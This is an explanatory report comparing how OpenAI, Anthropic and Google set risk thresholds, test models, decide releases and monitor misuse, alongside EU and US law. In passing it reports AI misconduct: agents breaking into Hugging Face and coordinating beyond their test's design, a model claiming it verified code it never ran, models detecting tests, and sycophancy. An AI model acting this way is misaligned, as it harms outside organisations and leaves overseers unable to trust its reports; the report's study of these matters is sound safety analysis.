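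OpenAI and Anthropic set different thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI counts self-improvement as critical if a model helps to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. AI research at three times its earlier pace could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not this OpenAI threshold. The comparison is rough because the companies use different baselines and each has a second way for a model to qualify. OpenAI also has a lower, "high" threshold for models as useful as giving each of its researchers a capable research assistant.

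The most surprising gap in Anthropic's list is cyberattacks, which have no threshold of their own even though Anthropic has reported that criminals and a suspected state group used Claude to break into organisations. The policy focuses on the gravest dangers, such as threats to human survival or the collapse of global systems, and leaves other harms to separate work, so the lack of a threshold doesn't mean that Anthropic ignores cyberattacks.

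Anthropic handles other harms partly through its usage policy. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) reports that the version in force since 12 November bans all deceptive campaigns, political or commercial. The ban covers fake accounts, hiding who is behind a message, and building tools for influence operations. Such a policy restricts what customers may do, but it doesn't set a level of persuasive ability at which Anthropic must protect people better.

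### Revisions since August 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a critical level of capability. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, would reach that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then promised on 18 August to extend the framework to cover safeguards in both training and release, but gave no date for the change.

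OpenAI had apparently still not published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by mid-November, although it had released GPT-6 Astra. The announcements on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November do not include one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, offered early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. The company was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explained the company's protections during research, internal use and public release.

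The changes OpenAI announced in August mostly concern how it contains and monitors powerful models. They are a natural response to the Hugging Face incident, but they wouldn't return persuasion to the list of risks OpenAI assesses or add gradual social harms to it.

Anthropic revises its policy more often, with five versions between February and July 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new weapons. Frequent revision lets a company correct a badly worded threshold, but also move a threshold as its models approach it, so outsiders need to compare the old wording with the new.

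### What the law adds

European law has done the most to widen the list. The EU's AI Act sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can sign a Code of Practice to show how they meet them. The Code names four systemic risks, by which the EU means large-scale risks specific to such models: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's governance document lists the same four, so European law is very probably why manipulation came back. The Code also calls for measurable risk tiers for each named risk, which may make it hard for OpenAI to leave manipulation without them.

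Developers who sign the Code must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These could include mass dependence on chatbots. But the developer first judges which risks qualify, and it can argue that a harm is not specific to the most capable models. OpenAI's document still lists only the four risks that the Code names.

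California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, has a narrower scope. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Manipulation is not on the list, and the single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up across millions of users.

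New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its final version closely follows California's law. Both laws make companies' voluntary promises legally binding but do little to widen the range of risks companies have to consider.

Older laws cover more kinds of harm. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, even though the known damage at Hugging Face was far below $1 billion. The state accuses the company of breaking consumer protection law and creating a public nuisance, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the attorney general's office, alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. No court has ruled on these claims.

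Such a lawsuit doesn't depend on whether a company listed the risk beforehand. But a court usually acts after something has gone wrong, and its ruling may take years. General laws give developers a reason to be careful but don't specify which tests to run.

### The case for a short list

A framework is useful only if it can change what a company does. If a company promises to delay any model that passes a specific test, outsiders can check whether it keeps the promise. But managers who promise to delay any model that might weaken democracy can always decide that a particular model won't. OpenAI's requirement that risks be measurable helps to avoid promises of the second kind.

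A short list also lets developers concentrate their effort. Testing for biological weapons risks takes virologists, laboratory work and months of preparation, and a company that spread the same staff over thirty risks might test none of them well. OpenAI gives a similar reason for setting a high threshold for severe harm.

Developers are also badly placed to judge some social effects. GitHub Copilot appears to have reduced the hiring of junior programmers, but it also helps people write software. Few people would want its maker to decide alone whether that benefit justifies the harm for a whole country. If one company withheld its assistant, firms could buy a rival's, whereas a government can support young workers whichever product their employers choose.

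### Harms without an owner

The argument for leaving a harm for others to address works only if someone else takes responsibility for it. None of the three frameworks has a threshold for anything like the hypothetical insulin shortage that several firms' assistants cause together. Such a shortage could happen even if everyone involved followed their own rules, and the medicines regulator may learn of the danger only when patients run out of insulin.

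OpenAI's critics can also question how firm the measurability criterion is, because whether a risk can be measured depends partly on whether anyone has funded the research needed to measure it. Biological risk would look much less measurable without expensive work such as the laboratory trial with novices. If no company tracks a danger, a good test for it may never be developed, and without one the danger can't qualify for tracking.

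OpenAI created its Research Categories for capabilities that aren't ready for formal thresholds. The categories could also cover harms that build up slowly, but they don't include persuasion or dependence. There is little practical reason to leave these two out, since researchers have already measured both in experiments.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. Sycophancy was not one of the risks the company tracked, and OpenAI added specific tests for it only after the release went wrong. It didn't have to classify sycophancy as a catastrophic risk to add them. The case suggests that someone inside a company needs to be responsible for each harm.

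The same approach would work for manipulation and dependence, since a developer can compare a new model with the last one before release and change the model if it does worse. It works much less well for job losses, which depend on what thousands of employers do with the product. A developer can still help by sharing data on how people use its models at work, but governments will have to decide how much disruption is acceptable.

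## How a model is tested and its release decided

A developer that uses a capability threshold has to find out whether a model has reached it and decide what to do if it has. Google describes how it does this in version 3.1 of its framework. A member of the research organisation GovAI wrote in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that this version's procedure was easier to understand than earlier ones.

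### Google's procedure

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Research and expert knowledge about routes to harm | Specific scenarios and a capability threshold |
| Early-warning tests | The model, with tools a real user might add | Evidence of how close the model is to the threshold |
| Alert threshold | The test results and expert opinion | An alarm, or none |
| Expert review | The alarm and any other evidence | A plan for responding |
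| Safeguards | The plan | Protection against misuse and theft |
| Residual risk assessment | Tests of the safeguards, the size of the release, past misuse, rival models | An estimate of the risk that remains |
| Safety case | All the evidence so far | A structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Release decision | The estimate and the safety case | Approval, or more work |

A mistake at one step carries over to the next. Google designs its tests around the threats it has identified, so if its threat model leaves out a route to harm, the tests will probably miss it too. OpenAI, for instance, set up its July 2026 cyber test for agents working alone, but hundreds of them found one another and cooperated.

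Google runs its early-warning tests before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, though it may skip them for a small release to trusted testers. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, so a series of small updates shouldn't add up unnoticed. But the comparison relies on measures such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, which could miss an update that improved the model only at laboratory chemistry. Google may also run lighter versions of the early-warning tests, which would make it less likely to miss such an update.

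The alert threshold is slightly below the capability threshold, to leave time to react. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and models gain about 10 points between assessments. An alert threshold of 70 leaves just enough room. If the gain doubles to 20 points, a model could score 69 without triggering an alert, and its successor could pass 80 before anyone tests it. Google says it may test more often or adjust the alert threshold if progress speeds up. It may also change the threshold after an alert if reviewers decide the model is still far from dangerous. That makes sense when a test has turned out to be too easy, but a company in a hurry could use the same rule to dismiss a correct alert.

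The experts who review an alarm have to translate test results into possible harm. For Gemini 3 Pro's influence on views about investments, that would mean estimating how much real money people might lose. Suppose a fraudster uses such a model to contact a million people, and the model raises the share who put money into his fake fund from 0.3% to 0.5%. If each extra victim loses $5,000, the model has added 2,000 victims and $10 million in losses. A hundred such frauds would add up to the $1 billion in OpenAI's governance document. The experiments measured none of these inputs, so the experts would have to estimate them all.

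Developers limit what people can do with a released model by training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations and closing accounts. They also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove the refusals. For models that reach its misuse thresholds, Google recommends security designed to withstand dishonest employees and well-funded groups other than states.

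Residual risk is the risk that remains with these safeguards in place. If a model has reached one of the main thresholds, Google adds a safety case to its estimate of this risk. For a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, the safety case might depend on four claims: the filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, people who get around the filters soon lose their accounts, those people learn too little before then to make a weapon, and nobody can steal the weights. Reviewers who are 95% sure of each claim should be only about 81% sure that all four are true, if the claims are independent.

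Writing the argument down lets critics challenge specific claims. But the developer chooses the claims, and it usually wants to release the model. OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. This is a good habit because a company will find it harder to explain away a warning sign it named in advance.

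Google says the "appropriate governance function" makes the final decision. The GovAI critic objects that the framework doesn't specify who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree. The rules are also looser for use inside the company. A model that has reached a misuse threshold needs safeguards against misuse before Google releases it to outsiders, but not before Google uses it internally. High-risk internal uses do need safeguards under the rules on AI research and loss of control. Internal safeguards matter because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal use at their developer.

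### Four kinds of test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with a new model in June, gives an unusually detailed account of such tests. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant filters lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. For many of the tests, Anthropic used a version it had not trained to refuse harmful requests, since refusals would have hidden what the model could do.

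**Question sets and automated tasks** cost the least to run, and a developer can repeat them with every model. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a set of virology questions with images, compared with an average of 0.22 for experts. It also did better than at least three-quarters of 57 specialists on a task that involved working out how a string of genetic code affects a measured result, then designing better strings. The data had never been published, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

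Test scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model may know the answers to virology questions without being able to guide anyone through an experiment. It can also score badly for trivial reasons. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, slightly below an earlier model's 0.81 and the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic did not think the model had become less capable, because its answers were shorter and often left out small steps that earned marks.

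In **expert red-teaming**, specialists try to get harmful help from a model. Biologists and chemists, including an outside panel from the consulting firm Deloitte, worked with Mythos 5 on each stage of developing a weapon. They found it very good at using published research and combining knowledge from different fields. But its plans were overoptimistic and they repeatedly had to make it revise them, and it sometimes identified a flaw in a request and went ahead anyway. Red-teaming can reveal problems that no question set covers, but its results depend on the skill and patience of a few people, and a determined attacker may have more time than they do.

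**Trials with people** measure uplift directly. Anthropic had seven chemists plan with the model and three others plan with only the internet. The seven did significantly better, but one unusually strong or weak chemist in a group of three could change the result a lot. In a biological trial, five teams of three used the model and reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Such trials are much quicker than the eight-week laboratory experiment with novices, but they don't test practical work, only planning.

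**Tests of safeguards** check whether people can get round a model's protections. Anthropic had its own testers and the UK's AI Security Institute test Fable 5's cyber filters, and it offered rewards to outsiders who found weaknesses. It concluded that breaking the filters was extremely difficult but not impossible. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any request that the filters catch. If the filters work, someone asking about a dangerous subject gets roughly the help that Opus 4.8 could already give.

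Filters also catch harmless requests. Anthropic says it prioritized wide coverage over precision to launch Fable 5 sooner. If, hypothetically, 1 in 10,000 biology questions is dangerous, a filter that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the rest will stop about 200 harmless questions for every dangerous one. Tests therefore need to include questions from ordinary students and researchers as well as attackers. Otherwise, a filter that blocked nearly everything would look excellent.

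### The verdict on Mythos 5

Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5 had reached either of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It wrote that it was hard to be fully confident about CB-1, the threshold for help with existing weapons, but it treated the threshold as reached and applied the matching safeguards, as it had for earlier models. This avoids a long argument about a borderline case. It is also the safer choice, since unnecessary safeguards inconvenience some users, while leaving out necessary ones could lead to deaths.

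Whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-2, the threshold at which a model can replace the rare experts needed for new weapons, was a closer decision than for any earlier model. Some of the strongest evidence that it had came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists.

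Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Expert graders estimated that plans like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

Six teams are too few to show that generalists with a model are better than specialists with one. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by luck one time in five. The result matters even if generalists aren't better, because CB-2 concerns whether a model can make up for missing expertise, and the specialists should usually have won if their knowledge still gave them a large advantage.

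The evidence against CB-2 mainly concerns the model's judgement. Anthropic found that the model was good at extending published work but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also accepted bad assumptions and underestimated how errors build up over a long project. Nobody tested its biological designs in a laboratory, so it is unclear whether they would work. Anthropic gave less weight to impressive results from short tests because AI often does worse in real work than on well-defined tasks.

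Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached the CB-2 threshold, but that it could probably speed up an expert team working on a new biological weapon and materially increase the team's chances of success. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is about replacing experts. If a model raised the chance of success from 2% to 4% for a team that already had the right experts, it would double the danger from that team without replacing anyone. A model can therefore remain below the threshold and still add to the risk that the threshold exists to prevent.

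Anthropic also added filters to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biological research, and began a programme to give vetted scientists access to the restricted abilities. It judged the remaining risk of catastrophe from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model and very uncertain. It warned that a determined attempt by a highly capable state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing the weights.

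### Verdicts on later models

Later assessments relied partly on earlier ones. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also judged that Opus 5 posed a very low risk of harm through its own misaligned behaviour, partly because the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose a very low risk. This approach saves a lot of work and is reasonable if the earlier assessment was right, but any mistake in that assessment carries over to the next one.

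In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion on weapons for Mythos 5.1 (CB-1 but not CB-2), though it said it was somewhat uncertain. It kept the same biological safeguards for the public version, Fable 5.1.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the published evidence, says the verdict depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for CB-2 in May. Experts can notice dangers that no automated test measures, but a company can't easily repeat their work for every new version. Comparing two models is also harder if different people tested them.

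### What a failed test leaves open

If a model performs a dangerous task in a test, it can do that task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 3% of the time would still fail all 100 attempts in about one test in twenty. If 1,000 people then each used the model to try the task once, about 30 would succeed. In a test of only eight attempts, a model with a 30% success rate would fail every attempt about 6% of the time.

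Better tools can also make a model more capable after its release. Google tries to allow for this by testing models with extra computing power and the kinds of software that people are likely to build around them, but its testers have weeks or months, while users may have years. This problem is smaller for AI research, because Google doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into using its models for that research than it does. It can therefore use records of its own progress as evidence.

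The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict a model's real-world behaviour. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable.

One response is to assume that a model has crossed a threshold unless the developer can rule this out, because proof might come only from an attack. OpenAI reports that it has done this even without direct evidence that its models had crossed a threshold. In August 2026 it could not rule out that Astra would reach the critical level of cyber capability.

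But such caution does not by itself prevent a model's release, and OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's governance document, a model that reaches a higher tier can still be released if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Much then depends on the tests of those safeguards. These tests have the same weakness, because somebody else may find a way round a filter that the testers could not.

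As models improve, fewer tests can rule out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says its models now score too high on its automated tests for the results to definitively rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI research. To assess Mythos 5, it relied heavily on how the model performed in its employees' daily work. In a sample of 886 uses, Anthropic counted 41 in which the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and 16 in which it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case, the model told the user it had verified a revenue-reporting program from end to end without having run it, and the program failed when the user ran it immediately afterwards.

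These errors are good evidence that Mythos 5 could not simply replace Anthropic's researchers. They are weaker evidence that it could not speed up research, because an unreliable assistant can still save time if someone checks its work. Anthropic therefore also looked for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress caused by AI, and did not find one. Outsiders can't check part of that conclusion, because Anthropic has not published the internal measurements behind it.

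### The comparison with rival models

Google sets its misuse thresholds by comparison with a world without generative AI, but it may accept a risk partly because of rival models. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards.

Suppose that without generative AI there is a 1% chance each year of a successful biological attack. Five companies then release models one after another, each slightly more helpful to attackers than the last. Every company is willing to add up to 0.5 percentage points to the existing risk. The figures are invented:

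| Release | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Added to existing risk | Added to a world without generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Second | 1.4% | 1.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Third | 1.8% | 2.2% | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Fourth | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Fifth | 2.6% | 3.0% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |

All five companies stay within their limit, but the risk triples. If an attack would kill 10,000 people, expected deaths rise from 100 a year to 300. If the companies had measured the risk against a world without generative AI and kept the limit of 0.5 points, only the first release would have passed.

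The total doesn't have to grow like this. If the second model offered attackers the same help as the first, and they could already use the first as much as they liked, releasing the second might add no risk. The risk grows when each new model is a little more capable, has weaker safeguards or reaches more people.

A company can reply that little would change if it alone refused to release its model. If the fifth company withheld its model permanently and nobody took its place, it would prevent 40 expected deaths a year. If a rival released a similar model a month later, the delay would prevent only about three. Refusing could make things worse if customers, including the dangerous ones, moved to a competitor with poorer safeguards.

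This reply may be right for each company and still lead to a bad result for everyone, because all five can use it. It also lets the least careful company lower the standard for the rest. If that company later withdraws its model or improves its filters, the others' models account for more of the remaining risk, and their original reason for accepting that risk no longer holds. A company that justifies a release by pointing to a rival's bad safeguards should therefore reconsider its decision whenever the rival's product changes.

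Google writes that its safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. It treats rival models as one consideration among several, so their existence doesn't automatically justify a release. Anthropic also compared its model with others when it considered whether a state might get access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards. It did not think the risk was higher than for models already on the market.

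A shared limit on total risk would help more than any one company's restraint. If the five companies agreed to keep the total below 2% a year, the first two releases could go ahead, but the third would need better safeguards. The total would be difficult to estimate, and a company outside the agreement could still push it above the limit. In the meantime, developers could publish both comparisons, showing how much risk a model adds to today's world and how much has built up since generative AI appeared.

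### Testing behaviour as well as ability

Most capability thresholds concern what a model can do, but the danger also depends on what it is inclined to do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were dangerous partly because of their inclinations, and a less able model can also be dangerous if it readily helps anyone who asks.

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, recommends using tests of a model's ability together with safety benchmarks, which measure things like how often a model gives harmful answers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the proposal, but it is an outside expert's work and not the Commission's own position. It concerns which general-purpose models the EU should classify as posing systemic risk, and therefore subject to stricter duties. Developers could use the same idea when deciding whether to release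 a model, though the proposal isn't a rule for that decision.

To limit the cost, Vanschoren suggests giving every general-purpose model a fairly cheap initial test. Only models that are capable enough, show warning signs of manipulation or loss of control, or are meant for high-risk fields such as medicine would go on to the expensive safety tests. However, this would exempt many models of moderate ability, and a main argument for safety benchmarks is that such models may still help with an attack. Adding a few questions about weapons to the initial test would reduce this problem without making the test much more expensive.

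Vanschoren describes safety benchmarks as immature, especially for manipulation and loss of control, and warns that developers could manipulate the results if nobody sets common procedures. Some benchmarks already reveal basic faults in models. Many models fail more than 10% of the time on AILuminate, which uses prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers. Some of its prompts are private because a developer could train a model to pass a fixed set. Vanschoren recommends that authorities update the tests about every six months.

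### Outside evaluators

The people who test a model usually work for the company that wants to sell it. Outside testers have less reason to hope for a particular result, and they may think of attacks that the company's staff missed. But their access and time limit what they can find.

Google says it may involve outside experts, and OpenAI says it may ask them to test safeguards or advise on a release. Neither company commits in its framework to outside testing of every new frontier model. The GovAI critic points out that Google doesn't specify when experts would take part, what they would do or what information they would receive. The critic notes that Anthropic has gone somewhat further by saying it will seek outside review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions.

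For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran most of the tests itself but used outsiders for several important ones. METR's tests supported Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not reached the threshold for automated research. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied and graded biological design tests that used unpublished data. Anthropic considers outside testers' results when deciding whether to release a model, but its Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the model's abilities affect the company's risk assessment.

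Publishing detailed evidence lets people without special access join in assessing a model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of such reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to. He assumes that the company isn't leaving out the worst of it, which readers can't verify from the report.

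An evaluator inside the company could check more if the contract gave them a version of the model without refusals, the full test records and the right to publish a disagreement. They would also need to start early, because a week before a planned launch they would have time to repeat some question sets and try to break the filters, but not to run a trial with people. A serious finding would also reach managers when delay is most expensive, and under all three frameworks the company still makes the decision.

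## How developers watch for harm after release

Developers keep looking for harm after a release because tests before release cover only a tiny part of a popular model's use. A failure that happens once in a million conversations would probably never appear in those tests, but a product with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

### What tests before release can miss

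Signs of distress can be spread over weeks of ordinary conversations, which are hard to imitate in a test. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) compared how six models responded when users revealed their distress all at once or gradually. The two Claude models met support workers' standards in 68–97% of the all-at-once conversations and 59–87% of the gradual ones, a smaller gap than for the other models. The problem may affect many people, since a third of the 2,028 people in a UK survey had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social conversation.

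Coordinated campaigns are even harder to see in a single conversation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company banned. One group posed as Americans and wrote comments blaming data centres for high electricity bills. The other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. A real American could have written any one of the comments about electricity bills, so investigators had to compare accounts, prompts and posts on the social network X to find the campaign. Outsiders can't inspect the ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI has a stake in this debate because it needs data centres.

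### Monitoring as a substitute for testing

Because of campaigns like these, OpenAI prefers to monitor for harmful manipulation after release rather than test for it beforehand. Its argument doesn't cover a chatbot that manipulates one person over a long relationship. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, defines manipulation more broadly, to include influence that takes place over many exchanges and that people can't reasonably detect.

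Monitoring usually finds harm only after it has begun, and how much this matters depends on how fast the harm develops. Most of the posts OpenAI traced to the two campaigns got little or no response, so the delay probably did little damage. Data theft is much faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group, who used Claude to break into companies. At one software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. They also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, and banning their accounts did not recover what they had stolen.

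Some monitoring is fast enough to prevent harm. Anthropic blocks certain hacking requests to its most capable models as they arrive, and it found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models in the period it studied. This result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the blocking works, because few people have access to Mythos and the company can count only the misuse it detects.

### From a flag to a ban

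Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, programs that score messages for signs of a particular harm. A high score can block an answer or send the conversation to a human reviewer. If the reviewer finds a serious breach, the company can close the account, and investigators may look for other accounts run by the same people. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators also try to identify who is behind the activity, then use what they learn to strengthen its defences.

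OpenAI also collects leads from users' support tickets, reporting forms, employees, regulators and the press. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) says that a tip from WhatsApp led the company to a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for romance and investment scams. A messaging service can notice when an account writes to hundreds of strangers, but OpenAI can't tell this just from messages drafted in ChatGPT.

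User reports work best when the user knows that something has gone wrong. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery has no reason to complain about it, and the victim of a romance scam may not know that a model wrote the messages.

Bans are also fairly easy to get round. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so the operators of the two campaigns used software that hid their location. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an access key stolen from a victim. A company that looked only at the account would have suspected the victim.

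### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, the results would be:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
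| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, or about 0.9%. The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = (harmful share × catch rate) ÷ (harmful share × catch rate + harmless share × false-alarm rate)

Because nearly all users are harmless, even a small false-alarm rate means that most flagged users are innocent. If the company automatically banned everyone it flagged, it would punish about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one. The same problem makes it hard for OpenAI to estimate how many of its users are in distress.

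Human review would correct many of these mistakes, but it would take many people. If a product had 100 million conversations a day and each flag took three minutes to check, the company would need about 6,300 reviewers working eight hours a day. If a second automated check were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, about 120 reviewers could handle the remaining flags, nearly half of which would be correct. The company would then miss about 10% of harmful conversations instead of 5%. In practice the second check would probably help less, because two classifiers are likely to make mistakes on the same conversations.

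Review also reduces users' privacy. In the example, reviewers would read about a million harmless conversations a day, many of them sensitive because they resemble harmful ones. A nurse might have asked about overdoses, or a teenager might have described abuse at home. If users know that a stranger may read such conversations, some will stop having them. The reviewers spend their days looking for violence, abuse and suicidal thoughts. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said that similar work had damaged their mental health.

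### Studying conversations without reading them

A developer can learn how people use its model without learning who they are. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, uses language models to process conversations and shows analysts overall figures and summaries of groups of similar conversations.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used Clio to look for conversations on Claude.ai that might weaken users' control over their own beliefs, values or actions. Language models classified each conversation in a random sample and checked for warning signs, such as a user who treats the assistant as an authority with definitive answers or needs it to get through daily life. Clio then grouped descriptions of the behaviour and wrote summaries with illustrative quotes that were not the users' exact words.

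The study covered about 1.5 million conversations and found a severe potential for such harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000. The rate was higher when people talked about personal subjects such as relationships. Users tended to rate the worrying conversations more favourably, which is another reason not to rely on their complaints.

Because the rate is so low, false alarms could account for much of it. The study also used warning signs that were identifiable from a single conversation, so it could easily miss a dependence that grew over several months. It measured the potential for harm instead of harm itself because it could not track what people did after they closed the app.

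### What Anthropic counted in 832 banned accounts

Threat reports describe people a company has caught misusing its systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That figure covers only misuse that OpenAI found and chose to report, so it isn't an estimate of all misuse.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic chose these from a larger set of banned accounts because it knew enough about what they had done. The researchers counted 13,873 actions in summaries of each account's activity and sorted them using a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

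They then gave each account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points were for the attacker's intent, skill and similar signs of danger, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or possible damage. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

About 69% of the attackers had used Claude to develop tools for an attack, while only 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. Those who had used it to move between machines averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to danger. The suspected Chinese state group that attacked about thirty organisations scored the maximum of 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk attackers. A system that flagged only unusually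 busy accounts could have missed it.

Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. The share of dangerous attackers in Anthropic's sample could have risen by this much without any change in the attackers. Suppose that 100 dangerous and 200 less dangerous attackers used Claude in each half of the year. If Anthropic documented 50 dangerous attackers and 100 others in the first half, a third of its sample would be dangerous. If it documented all 100 dangerous attackers but only 80 others in the second half, the share would be 56%. The actual rise probably has several causes, since the researchers also saw more attackers asking for help inside networks they had entered. But Claude itself graded the attackers' technical skill, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the scoring without access to the accounts.

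### Reporting incidents to governments

A company can choose what to include in a threat report, but the law requires it to report some incidents. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident". The EU's AI Act requires the developers of models with systemic risk to report a "serious incident", and the Code of Practice fills in the details. The reporting rules are:

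| | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights; death or injury from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape controls | Deaths; serious harm to physical or mental health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches, and some other harms |
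| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| First deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health |
| Later reports | The developer may amend its report | Updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

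The EU's rules cover more of the harms from ordinary use than California's do. If a chatbot's advice led to one patient's death, the developer might have to report it in Europe but probably not in California, where a single death counts only if it follows a loss of control or interference with the model's weights. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so only California's rule on deception might apply to it. That rule applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it excludes tests designed to provoke the behaviour.

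The European reports should also be more useful than California's for working out what happened. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must include the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the company's response. California's law requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model.

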